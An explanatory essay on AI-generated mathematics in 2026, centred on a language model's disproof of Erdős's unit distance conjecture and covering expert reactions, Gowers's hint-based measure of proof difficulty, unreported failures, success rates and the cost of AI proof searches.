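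In February, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a test made up of ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their current research. They had picked questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's answers correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. These were real research questions, but each was one step in a mathematician's larger project, and the teams gave their models varying amounts of help. After analysing the results, Litt wrote that AI was very likely "bigger than the computer", but it was another three months before he saw an autonomous result that he found exciting in itself.

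People and AI, working separately or together, solved about fifty more Erdős problems in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Several of the solutions were no harder than challenging homework. One of the better results was on problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Price and Barreto's work with AI on the problem led to a paper in May, written with Tao and other established mathematicians.

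The earlier language-model results with the least human help were on minor problems, and people had done much of the work behind the more interesting ones. The unit distance disproof was the first case of a language model autonomously finding an argument that settled a problem many specialists had tried to solve. All three versions of the claim therefore hold up reasonably well, though the Robbins problem may be an exception to OpenAI's.

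### Google's nine Erdős problems

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google said that its AI system, AlphaProof Nexus, had solved nine open Erdős problems, two of which had been open for more than fifty years. The system wrote its proofs in Lean. Aaronson noted that many of the problems were in additive combinatorics, the study of patterns that appear when one adds sets of numbers.

Google's researchers tried their system only on problems already stated in formal logic. It solved nine of the 353, about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Google therefore reported the number of failures, which OpenAI's announcement did not. But none of the nine had the standing of the unit distance problem, and a problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty, since a problem can stay open for fifty years because hardly anyone has tried it. Kai Williams, who wrote the article in Understanding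 AI, considered OpenAI's result more impressive than Google's nine or any of the earlier work.

### A trend or a break?

Williams saw the model's complete proof as the next step in AI's progress rather than "a radical break". Three years earlier, language models had struggled with arithmetic. In 2025 they began to excel in school competitions, and by January 2026 they were contributing to research in narrow settings, with people doing much of the interpretation. Williams also thought that the model's method resembled AlphaEvolve's, since it improved an existing construction. MIRI likewise called the proof part of a general trend, and Bloom wrote that it "echoes previous achievements", in which AI had persisted with approaches that people dismissed. Even OpenAI described the progress as "not unexpected".

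*Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who says that computer tools had been searching neglected areas of mathematics for years. He found it notable that a model could now do this by reasoning in words, without the elaborate surrounding programs that most such tools need. Newport also wrote that mathematicians had picked the counterexample out of a long transcript, which would make the result less autonomous, but the model's original answer, which OpenAI printed, shows that they did not.

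Others described a sharper change. Aaronson thought mathematics was "over the top of this particular rollercoaster" and would keep accelerating. Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American it was "quite a different world than in December of last year". Quanta Magazine reported that many mathematicians spoke of a phase transition, although by then OpenAI had announced ten more results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) correctly calls the disproof "qualitatively different from solving benchmark or Olympiad problems", but the open problems AI had been solving since January are a closer comparison.

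Part of the disagreement arises because Williams was describing the models' abilities, which improved step by step, while mathematicians mostly see finished results. Those results can change suddenly even when ability grows steadily, because a proof fails if a single step is missing. A model that was almost good enough to complete a proof in March and slightly better in May would seem to have improved suddenly.

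The number of attempts can have the same effect. Litt pointed out that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from working through whole lists of problems. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving any one of a set of famous problems, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, if it tries 50 problems, and above 99% if the same model tries 500. OpenAI's announcement didn't give the size of its collection, so we can't tell from the disproof alone how much of the change came from a better model.

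The answer affects what to expect next. If the disproof continued a trend, a forecaster can extend the trend and expect AI to solve harder problems, as long as whatever drives it continues. If it was a break from the trend, the earlier record is a poor guide and the forecast depends on what caused the break. A new training method could lead to many more such results once other companies adopt it, but few would follow if the cause was a problem unusually well suited to AI.

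Gasarch raised this last possibility on the blog Computational Complexity. He noted that the answer was a counterexample, the mathematics it needed already existed, and the problem was interesting, and he called this combination "a perfect storm that we might not see again for a while". Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. Litt thought the model "got lucky" in finding a problem where experts had missed something, but guessed that such problems would turn out not to be rare.

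Days after the announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got a disproof from GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, by adding a small hint. These results suggest that OpenAI's model was not far ahead of its rivals, which is consistent with a general trend. But all of these models worked on the same problem, so the results don't rule out that it suited AI unusually well. Google's nine solutions covered other problems, but less important ones.

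Later results soon undermined the idea of a perfect storm. Liu's history also includes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, also found with AI, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Even so, AI did not routinely solve open problems. In September, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI on 68 open Erdős problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. With a budget of $300 per problem, the AI solved 3% of them.

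## Does finding a counterexample show the abilities that research needs?

Timothy Gowers first heard about the unit distance result in a video call with OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, and mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, he recalls spending that evening adjusting his world view, because an AI that could find such a proof might soon leave mathematicians with little to do. The next morning he learned from an email that the model had disproved the conjecture, "which came as a big relief".

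The model solved a famous problem alone, but it did so by finding a counterexample. Someone looking for a counterexample can try one construction after another and might get lucky. Proving the conjecture would have meant ruling out every arrangement of points, which specialists expected to take a major new idea. Gowers could therefore imagine a model finding a counterexample while still lacking some essential mathematical ability, though he did not claim that this had happened. Thomas Bloom had a similar reaction. He would have found a proof "truly incredible", but he was less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's grid.

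*GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) proposes pointing AI at conjectures that may be false, because a single example is enough to refute a general claim. But no single set of points can refute Erdős's conjecture. The model had to prove something about an infinite family of sets, which made its disproof a theorem about number fields as well as a counterexample.

In August, after OpenAI had announced ten more results, Gowers (2026) returned to the distinction in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He compares Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes, with Gluskin's 1981 result that some n-dimensional spaces differ from each other about as much as they can. Written in symbols, the two statements have almost the same form, yet mathematicians call the first a theorem and the second an example. He adds that people proving a general theorem also search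 for things, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work or an intermediate property that links two others.

Counterexamples also vary widely in difficulty, so judging what the model achieved requires knowing how hard this one was to find. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers, with up to three attempts at each. A model acting as reviewer classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two attempts as "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. One was a graph with a single vertex, which probably exposed careless wording rather than a false idea. Only six counterexamples came from the third attempt, and the reviewer classed five of those as requiring a choice that wasn't obvious. Erdős's conjecture was precisely stated,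 and specialists had worked on it for decades, so no off-the-shelf counterexample was available.

### Measuring difficulty in hints

Gowers runs a group at Cambridge that works on automatic theorem proving, and he and three colleagues there had been discussing how to measure the difficulty of a proof. Their informal idea is to find the shortest set of hints from which an expert could rebuild the proof. He calls this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data.

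The length of a hint is its number of bits, where one bit settles a choice between two options. Length alone won't do as a measure, because an expert without a k-bit hint could try all 2^k possible hints in turn. Gowers therefore suggests something like

difficulty = 2^k + t

where t is the time the expert needs to rebuild the proof once the hint is known. A longer hint leaves less work but is harder to guess. Suppose that a 10-bit hint leaves 5,000 units of work and a 20-bit hint leaves only 100. The first gives a total of 1,024 + 5,000 = 6,024, and the second gives more than a million, so the shorter hint is the better guide to how hard the proof is to find.

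Gowers points out that the formula leaves out the time an expert would waste on wrong hints. If the expert works for time t on each one before giving up, the total time is closer to 2^k × t. He also wants to count surprising hints as longer than their wording suggests, because people are unlikely to try them.

He imagines experts sharing a book of hints in which the most commonly useful ones have the shortest codes. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be these:

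1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise Erdős's grid.
3. Use number fields of increasing degree, with prime ideals of bounded norm. (The norm measures the size of a prime ideal.)

The first hint, to look for a disproof, can be worth more than one bit, even though the only alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers had thought a little about the problem himself, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. In information theory, learning that something is true is worth log₂(1/p) bits to someone who gave it a probability of p, so the hint would be worth five bits to a specialist who put the chance that the conjecture was false at 1 in 32.

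Specialists had a reason for their confidence in the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had also asked how few different distances n points can determine. If there are only m different distances among about n²/2 pairs, some distance must occur at least about n²/(2m) times, and the points can be rescaled so that this distance is 1. The unit distance conjecture therefore implies that m must be nearly as large as n. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved almost exactly that, with a lower bound of order n/log n. Gowers took their result as a sign that the unit distance conjecture would eventually be proved too, but the conjecture is false even though this consequence of it is true.

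Gowers thinks an expert given the second hint would soon see the grid points as Gaussian integers and replace them with the integers of a larger field. Will Sawin suggested the third hint. He expected it to bring substantial further progress, though probably not enough to make the rest of the proof an exercise. Gowers concluded that the full set of hints was still fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in the literature and an expert would only need to be told to look them up.

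He suspects that Guth and Katz's proof would need much longer hints, since it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. If so, the comparison would justify his relief. He admits that he is "speculating wildly", and he did not try to count the bits for either proof.

Each extra bit in a hint doubles the number of hints to try, so an AI model that searched blindly would need ten times as much computing power to find hints only about 3.3 bits longer. Such a model could solve many problems that need only short hints and then make very slow progress on the rest. A model that can tell early which hints are promising doesn't face the same limit.

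### Why people missed the construction

Bloom lists four conditions for a human to have found the disproof. A good mathematician would have had to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, and believe that other number fields were worth exploring. They would also have had to know enough class field theory, the part of number theory behind the infinite towers of fields, to see that existing results could finish the argument.

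The companion paper's contributors show how rare it was to know both the problem and the number theory. Noga Alon believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But the number theorists Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never come across it, and Daniel Litt knew little more than the statement from Bloom's website. Gowers knew the problem but not the number theory.

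Sawin explains why even someone with the right knowledge might have given up at the third condition. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose another number field, keep it fixed, and take more and more of its integers, but this only gives Erdős's bound again. The number of neighbours depends on how many usable prime ideals have norm below some limit X. In any fixed field there are about X/(2 log X) of them once X is large, so a field of degree 100 has no advantage over a field of degree 2. The smaller terms in the estimate differ, but they fluctuate, so each field is better at some sizes and worse at others. The calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of fields.

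The estimate X/(2 log X) holds only when X is large compared with the field. The model's construction avoids this limitation by fixing the primes and letting the field's degree grow.

A popular explanation of why AI is good at constructions doesn't fully fit this history. In *The Unit Distance Problem*, the programmer Bram Cohen argues that someone adjusting a construction gets clear partial results, whereas someone trying to prove that a thing cannot exist may see no progress until the end. That is plausible for many problems, but in this one, moving to fields of higher degree in the natural way would have brought no improvement. The gain appeared only when the model changed two things at once.

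Jacob Tsimerman came close to doing so. He had worked briefly on the problem and, at Boris Alexeev's suggestion, looked for a counterexample using a varying family of number fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but found this "very scary" because such arguments take a long time and often fail. He would have had to decide how large to make the primes and the region of points, and how much splitting to require. Requiring more splitting makes suitable fields harder to find. He made no progress and stopped.

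His attempt is a small test of Gowers's hints. Tsimerman already had the first two and part of the third, and he is an exceptional mathematician. Quanta Magazine reports that he received a Fields Medal in July and announced the same day that he was leaving academia for OpenAI. If the hints were not enough for him in the time he spent, the remaining work, t, must have been considerable. Models seem to do that part more easily, since GPT-5.5 completed a disproof after Xiao Ma gave it a small hint. Tsimerman suggested that AI's advantage may be that it can keep going through difficult calculations "without getting overwhelmed", though he added that this was not yet reliably true.

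### If attention was the bottleneck

Wood thinks the experts who studied the model's proof would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together a month earlier and had them spend as long looking for one as they later spent on the proof. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group, and the experts might not have agreed to join it.

Wood's scenario gives the experts more help than it seems to. Asking them to look for a counterexample is Gowers's first hint. Inviting several number theorists to work on a geometry problem is another, because it suggests that the answer involves number theory. The model received neither hint. Nobody can run Wood's experiment now that the answer is public. Tsimerman's failure is weak evidence against her claim, although he worked on the problem only briefly and without such a group. Her claim is still believable because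 the finished proof is short and the experts understood it quickly.

If she is right, a lack of attention held the field back, rather than a lack of ability. AI could then speed up mathematics without surpassing its experts. Suppose a specialist makes a serious attempt at two problems a year and solves one. A model that tries 1,000 problems and solves only 1% of them still produces ten solutions, even though the specialist is fifty times as likely to solve any given problem.

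Litt gives two reasons why people might overlook the answer to a famous problem. Specialists may have settled on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or the solution may require ideas from a field that few of them know. Both apply to the unit distance problem. He finds this uncomfortable because it suggests that pressure to specialise has deprived mathematics of some good work. In an interview for Breaking Math's *OpenAI Just Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem. Should Mathematicians Be Worried?*, he also discussed how a model can keep working on many problems at once, which no mathematician has the time to do.

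How much AI can add in this way depends on how many such problems remain. Litt mentions two earlier examples, the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture, which Zeev Dvir and Hao Huang respectively proved with short, clever arguments. He thinks such cases have been rare but expects to see quite a few more. His own field, arithmetic geometry, has so few researchers that arguably every problem in it lacks attention. But he says its well-known problems seldom yield to a clever argument and usually require new theory. An AI that only gave problems more attention would therefore help less there.

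AI also uses up attention, because people have to read what it produces. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI had written and checked, and that no human had read or ever would read. The unit distance proof took little of the experts' time because it was short and correct. As Wood points out, the public does not see all the times an AI's claimed proof was wrong. If checking takes as much expert time as the search saves, the bottleneck has only moved from searching to checking.

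### Was the idea original?

Shankar thought the model had contributed more than patience. He called the argument a very "human" proof, though an extremely ingenious one, and wrote that current models "go beyond just helpers to human mathematicians". He based this view on OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning, which showed the model moving quickly through a wide range of ideas until it reached the crucial one, then working out the details methodically. The summary also showed that it spent most of its effort trying to refute a conjecture that most experts believed.

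Shankar offers three possible explanations for that preference: good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, and a tendency to attempt constructions. Good intuition would help in almost any research, but a tendency to attempt constructions helps only when there is something to construct. One success isn't enough to tell which explanations are right. In the random sample that Jenne and colleagues used, the models offered 55 candidate proofs as well as 70 candidate counterexamples, so they don't only look for constructions. However, models, not experts, checked those answers. The evidence about how the model searched is also weaker than the evidence for the proof, because the outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's train of thought, according to Scientific American.

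Shankar assesses the idea's originality by separating it into two changes. The first, keeping the primes fixed and varying the field, is familiar in some parts of number theory. The second, using a tower of fields whose degree grows without limit, is much less common, especially for a problem in a fixed dimension. Wood adds that if a person had written the paper without citing the related earlier work, readers would assume the author had found those ideas independently. Readers can't assume this of a model that is in some sense familiar with all the published work. The model can be credited with recognizing that these ideas would solve this problem.

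In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The unit distance disproof is both, but that doesn't make it minor, because human mathematicians also publish a great deal of work that applies known techniques in new places. Bloom suggests asking whether people have learned anything new about the problem from a proof, and his answer for this one was "a moderated yes". The disproof showed that number theory has far more to contribute to discrete geometry than anyone had suspected, but it introduced no powerful geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

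Soon afterwards, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The model's idea was therefore useful beyond the problem it solved, which mathematicians look for in good research, but people rather than the model saw this second use.

### Gowers's bet and the moving standard

By August, Gowers had a more specific account of what the models lacked. He listed eight ways to search for an example. Models should be good at some of them, such as trying standard examples or choosing one at random, because wide knowledge and speed help there. Others require a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere, which Gowers calls a "nose". For example, a mathematician might make a guess, work out why it fails and use the failure to make a better one, but this wastes time if the original idea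 was hopeless. A nose lets people abandon most branches of a search that would otherwise be too large even for a computer.

His evidence came from working with GPT-5.6 Pro on open problems. He often got a reply claiming to have reduced his question to a narrower one without answering it. This sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. He suggests that this skill may be hard for models to learn because published proofs leave out the failed attempts. Giving up on bad ideas early also matters less for a fast machine.

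Running more copies of a model doesn't automatically solve this. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many AI agents propose strategies for a research problem and then combine the best of them. When many agents develop variants of one idea, the system can drop a rarer approach before any agent has explored it properly. The unit distance construction was the kind of unpopular idea that such a system might discard.

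Gowers did not present these weaknesses as permanent. In May he bet that progress would not soon plateau, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected. He thought a plateau was likely only if AI searched possible hints much less efficiently than people do, and he saw no obvious sign of that. Even if progress did stall, he wrote, people would still have trouble competing with AI, because they also struggle to find proofs that need long hints.

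He soon had personal evidence for the bet. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved a problem on its first attempt that he had spent considerable time on. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* rightly objects to reports that portrayed him as simply a sceptic, since he was describing what models had done so far and expected them to improve quickly.

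The programmer Nick Drozd answers the cautious view more bluntly, saying that people keep moving the standard AI has to meet. Recent history partly supports him. The Algorithmic Bridge recounts that in January, Litt judged AI to be at "about the level of a contest problem". Four months later, a model had settled a famous research problem, and people were discussing whether a counterexample built from known parts should count for as much as a proof.

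The charge is fair against anyone who had said that solving a famous open problem would be enough and then asked for more. It is less fair to Gowers, who was ready to change his whole outlook the evening he thought the model had found a proof. He had felt the difference between a proof and a counterexample before he knew anything about the construction. His estimate of the hints is easier to criticise, because he made it after experts had explained the solution to him, and a proof nearly always looks easier afterwards. Tsimerman warned in the same paper that it is "always tempting" to declare a finished proof obvious. A fairer test would be to give hints to experts who had not seen the answer and record how long they took.

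In August, Gowers set a standard in advance, saying he would accept that AI had overcome its weakness if it found a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find how many points one can choose from a certain kind of high-dimensional grid without three of them lying on a line. The 2016 solution greatly improved on the earlier bounds, used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and led to a flurry of further work. He wanted such a strong test because an idea that seems original may already be in the model's training data.

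## What do the success rate and the cost of the proof show?

When Gowers bet in May that AI would soon solve many more hard problems, he assumed that it would also get cheaper. He wrote in the paper by Alon and colleagues that small models usually catch up with what large ones could do a year earlier. Without such gains, he thought, solving lots of problems might cost too much. A forecast like his depends on how often a model succeeds and what each attempt costs, and one published proof doesn't show either.

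### The missing failures

OpenAI did not say how many Erdős problems it had tried or how many the model had failed to solve. In the June OpenAI Podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, OpenAI researcher Hongxun Wu described the problems as "a selected subset of Erdős problems" but gave no number. His colleague Lijie Chen said that the two of them had been testing two internal models, and that both had produced correct solutions to the unit distance problem.

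Forecasts depend heavily on how many problems OpenAI tried, and that number is missing. If OpenAI tried five, one success suggests a rate of about 20%, and a forecaster would expect the model to solve about 20 of the next 100 problems of the same kind. If OpenAI tried 500, one success suggests a rate of about 0.2%, and at that rate there is an 82% chance that the model solves none of the next 100. Even if OpenAI published a count of five, the true rate would remain very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for one success in five attempts runs from about 0.5% to 72%.

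In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said of AI mathematics in general that "successes are announced and failures are not," according to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the September test of AI on 68 open problems. He also complained that companies often leave out their costs and the help that people gave. The public wiki that tracks AI work on Erdős problems doesn't count the problems that people tried without success, as *From Solvers to Research* points out.

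A false proof that convinces people is worse than no proof. Wood warned in the companion paper that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians are not ready for this. She also noted that the public doesn't see all of AI's false proofs.

An AI grader that rarely makes mistakes can still approve more wrong proofs than correct ones if the model rarely solves a problem. Suppose a model attempts 500 problems, solves one, and writes a wrong proof for each of the others. If the grader passes the correct proof and 2% of the wrong ones, people would receive about eleven proofs to check, and about ten of them would be wrong.

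OpenAI's staff initially doubted the unit distance proof, much as this calculation suggests they should have. Chen recalled on the podcast that Mehtaab Sawhney first said the proof was definitely wrong, and later gave it a 50% chance of being right. Wei said he had waited for his colleagues to find the bug, because results that look too good to be true usually have one.

### Success in half of the runs

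OpenAI did publish one success rate. After verifying the proof, it ran its models on the unit distance problem again with different amounts of test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to work on a problem. The success rate rose with the amount of compute. Understanding AI reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the model solved the problem in about half of its runs with the most compute, and the researchers on the podcast gave the same figure.

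If each run has a 50% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that four runs all fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the chance of at least one success is about 94%. With a smaller budget that gave each run a 5% chance, four runs would have only a 19% chance of at least one success, and it would take 45 runs to reach 90%. Someone planning a search would use such figures to decide between a few long runs and many short ones.

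The chart shows that the model got the answer again in half of its later runs, so the disproof is very unlikely to have been a fluke. The 50% is also a fair estimate of the model's success rate on the unit distance problem, since OpenAI measured it with new runs. But OpenAI chose this problem for the chart because the model had already solved it, so the same rate can't be assumed for the other problems in the collection.

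If the model solves two problems in a collection of 100 half of the time and never solves the other 98, one run on each problem will give one success on average. If the company then reruns the solved problem, it will measure a success rate of about 50%, although the average over the whole collection is only 1%. More runs of that problem would make the 50% more precise but no more useful for predicting results on the other problems.

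Real results look much like this. Besides its main test, *FrontierMath Erdős* reports repeated attempts by an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with varying budgets and settings. The model solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved a third in two of four attempts, and two more in one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts on 56 other problems and solved none of them.

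The model succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7%. That rate is an average over a few problems the model could solve and many it could not. If every attempt had had a 7% chance of success, six successes in six attempts on the same problem would have been almost impossible, and so would 172 failures in a row. The main uncertainty about a new problem is which group it belongs to, and OpenAI's chart cannot be used to predict that.

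### How the choice of problems changes the rate

Several other tests published both their successes and their failures, and their success rates differ enormously.

| Test | Problems | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenne and colleagues | 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers | Median cost of $0.41 to $1.71 per attempt, up to three attempts | Candidate answers to 125 (about 60%), checked only by models |
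| Adamczewski | 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers | $50 per attempt | 147 solved (30%), checked in Lean |
| Google's AlphaProof Nexus | 353 statements of Erdős problems | A few hundred dollars per problem | 9 solved (2.5%), checked in Lean |
| *FrontierMath Erdős* | 68 of the most interesting open Erdős conjectures | $300 per problem | 2 solved (3%), checked in Lean |

The conjectures about sequences come from *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), which took them from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Adamczewski says that most have probably received little attention and that their importance is uncertain. The best model solved 44% of a random subset of 100, with a budget of $200 per attempt. Most of the Erdős problems in the last row have received decades of attention. The best model solved 3% of that list, with a budget larger than $200. A company could truthfully report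 a success rate near 3% or near 44%, depending on which list it used.

Even a published count of successes needs careful reading. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that the nine statements Google's system solved cover only seven Erdős problems, because some are parts or variants of the same problem. By the paper's count, the system unambiguously resolved four of the seven.

The 3% success rate may also understate how well AI would do on famous problems it has not yet tried. Thomas Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from those still open in August, after AI had solved the unit distance problem and two other famous Erdős problems, so the list leaves out some of the problems that suited AI best. The models also had to write their proofs in Lean, unlike OpenAI's model in May, so a model could find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it.

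### Repeats by other models

Xiao Ma got a disproof from the public model GPT-5.5 with a small hint, and Daniel Litt and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg argued over how much the hint had given away. Even a short hint can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose GPT-5.5 succeeds half of the time with the hint, but would think of the idea in the hint by itself in only one run in 100. Without the hint, it would then succeed in about one run in 200.

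According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic's staff got their disproof by giving the problem to many separate copies of Claude Mythos, which worked out possible approaches. One copy summarised these and passed them to more copies, which also worked separately. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model. Litt called its result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's, though Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's solution too.

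A weaker disproof can still refute the original form of Erdős's conjecture, which has the bound n^(1+C/log log n). Lean Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* describes a one-page disproof of this form by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Instead of the infinite towers, he adds the square roots of g primes to the Gaussian number system, which gives a field of degree 2^(g+1). He then builds the steps of length 1 from t other primes.

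Ignoring constants, each point then has at least e^(t × 2^g) neighbours on average, and there are at most e^(2^g × t log t) points. The first exponent divided by the second is 1/log t, so the number of unit distances is about n^(1+1/log t). Since log log n is roughly g, 1/log t exceeds C/log log n for any C if g is a large enough multiple of log t. But 1/log t still shrinks to 0 as t grows, so Alpöge's argument, unlike OpenAI's, doesn't refute the weaker conjecture of n^(1+o(1)).

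Alpöge's simpler argument would have satisfied OpenAI's prompt, which asked only for a disproof of the original form. A model therefore had more than one way to succeed, which makes the high success rate less surprising.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also came close. *Stellar Colosseum* reports that a system of many Gemini agents, with no internet access, produced a 22-page draft after 15 rounds of exploration. The agents independently found the central structure of OpenAI's solution. Cutting off the internet was sensible, because after 20 May a model that could search the web might find the published proof. OpenAI's model had web access, but it ran before the proof was published.

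The OpenAI researchers argued that these later efforts used more structure or steering than their own, which seems right for Ma's hint and for the teams of agents. People repeating the result also knew that AI could solve the problem, so they had good reason to keep trying. Groups that tried and failed had little reason to announce it, so the count of repeats, like the original result, may leave out failed attempts.

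Models can be very reliable on a problem that somebody has already solved. After Bloom and three colleagues had disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reported correct proofs in seven of eight independent trials. In the other trial, the argument was incomplete, and the model did not present it as finished. This behavior would reduce the checking that worries Wood, but one example can't show how common it is.

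Sholto Douglas, an engineer at Anthropic, took the Mythos result as a sign of "serious overhang", meaning that models could already make discoveries that nobody had asked them for. *Understanding AI* similarly asked what else GPT-5.5 might be able to do if people could buy it without anyone noticing that it could disprove a famous conjecture.

*FrontierMath Erdős* later gave a partial answer by testing five models, including GPT-5.5. With a budget of $300 per problem and no hints, GPT-5.5 solved none of the 68 problems. Some overhang existed in May, but it did not extend to most famous Erdős problems, at least at that price and with proofs in Lean.

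### What the proof cost

OpenAI's announcement did not include the cost of the proof. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, estimated that it took between 0.6 and 6.3 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which a 2-kilowatt heater would use in 18 minutes to about three hours. Gary Marcus objected that the estimate left out the development of the model and the failed attempts, though he later retracted part of his criticism.

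Outsiders can't check the energy estimate closely, because OpenAI published only a summary of the model's reasoning. One of the researchers on the podcast said the chain of thought was about 125 pages long, while Scientific American reported hundreds of pages, and neither figure includes the failed runs.

Marcus was right that failed attempts belong in the total, but they add less to the electricity use than one might expect. If only half of the runs succeed, the energy per success doubles to between 1.2 and 12.6 kilowatt-hours. If OpenAI ran the model once on each of 500 problems and each run used as much as Mollick estimated, the search would take between 300 and 3,150 kilowatt-hours, or $60 to $630 of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The full cost of a run also includes the chips and data centres.

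Cal Newport thought the model was probably "massively expensive to prompt". In the email that Marcus published the day after the announcement, Newport predicted that AI mathematics would move to smaller, cheaper models with more elaborate programs around them. He suspected that OpenAI ran the experiment more to market a powerful model than to advance the field. Ma's result weakens the argument about expense, because it came from GPT-5.5, an ordinary commercial product, although the model needed a hint.

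In later tests, the early version of GPT-6 Astra disproved one of the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* for $218 in 15 hours and proved another for $247 in 16 hours. Across repeated attempts at the first conjecture, its cheapest disproof cost $47 and took five hours. These published prices cover only the successful runs, as Mollick's estimate does.

A search costs far more than its successful runs. The main test spent roughly $20,000 to get those two results, and the average of about $10,000 per solution is over 40 times the cost of either successful run. With the extra attempts included, the total was more than $220,000 for five solved problems, or at least $44,000 each. The additional spending did produce important results, including a disproof of a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". A successful attempt at it cost $405, over the main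 test's limit of $300.

Searching for answers to easier problems can be cheap. Jenne and colleagues paid a median of $0.97 for the first attempt at each conjecture, $0.41 for the second and $1.71 for the third, and they retried only the unsolved conjectures. If those medians are close to the averages, all the attempts cost about $400, or roughly $3 per candidate answer. But no expert has checked those answers, and paying a specialist to spend even an hour on each would cost many times as much as finding them.

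Computers can take over some of the checking. According to Lean Reservoir, a group of AI systems directed from a single session of Anthropic's coding tool translated Alpöge's disproof into Lean in one working day. The disproof was much shorter than many AI proofs, and the translation relied on number theory libraries that other people had built.

The part of Marcus's objection that changes the total most is the separate cost of developing the model, for which OpenAI gave no figure. Suppose a company spends $500 million developing a model and $20,000 on a search that solves two problems. Charging the whole sum to those proofs would make each cost about $250 million, which would be misleading if the company also sells the model to millions of people for other work. Leaving out development would also be wrong, because the search couldn't be run without the model.

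How much of a model's development cost to count depends on the decision being made. A mathematician with access to a finished model needs to know only what the next search will cost, including failed attempts and the time spent checking answers. A government deciding whether to fund a new model for science would also have to count the development cost, divided among all the discoveries the model is likely to make.

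## Why did writers announce a golden age of mathematics in August 2026?

On 1 August 2026, ten weeks after the unit distance disproof, OpenAI published ten more AI results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. This time the company said roughly what it had cost to find them, but it still didn't say how many attempts had failed. Less than three weeks later, The Irish Times published *A golden age of mathematics may be at hand* (2026), an essay by the Irish mathematician Peter Lynch. New Scientist had already used the phrase in a late June headline, which the logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) quotes in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*: "A golden age of maths is dawning and mathematicians are freaking out."

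### The results of the summer

The best-controlled evidence came in June, from a second round of the First Proof test. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but never posted online. Expert referees judged the answers for correctness and writing quality. On seven problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. That figure combines the best answers from all four systems, so each system may have solved fewer than seven.

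Several famous conjectures were then disproved in July. On 20 July Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map over the complex numbers can be undone near every point, another polynomial map undoes it everywhere. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more conjectures refuted in the next ten days. One was a 30-year-old conjecture about sending shipments through a network without splitting them, and the other was James Clerk Maxwell's 153-year-old conjecture about the points where the forces from a set of electric charges cancel.

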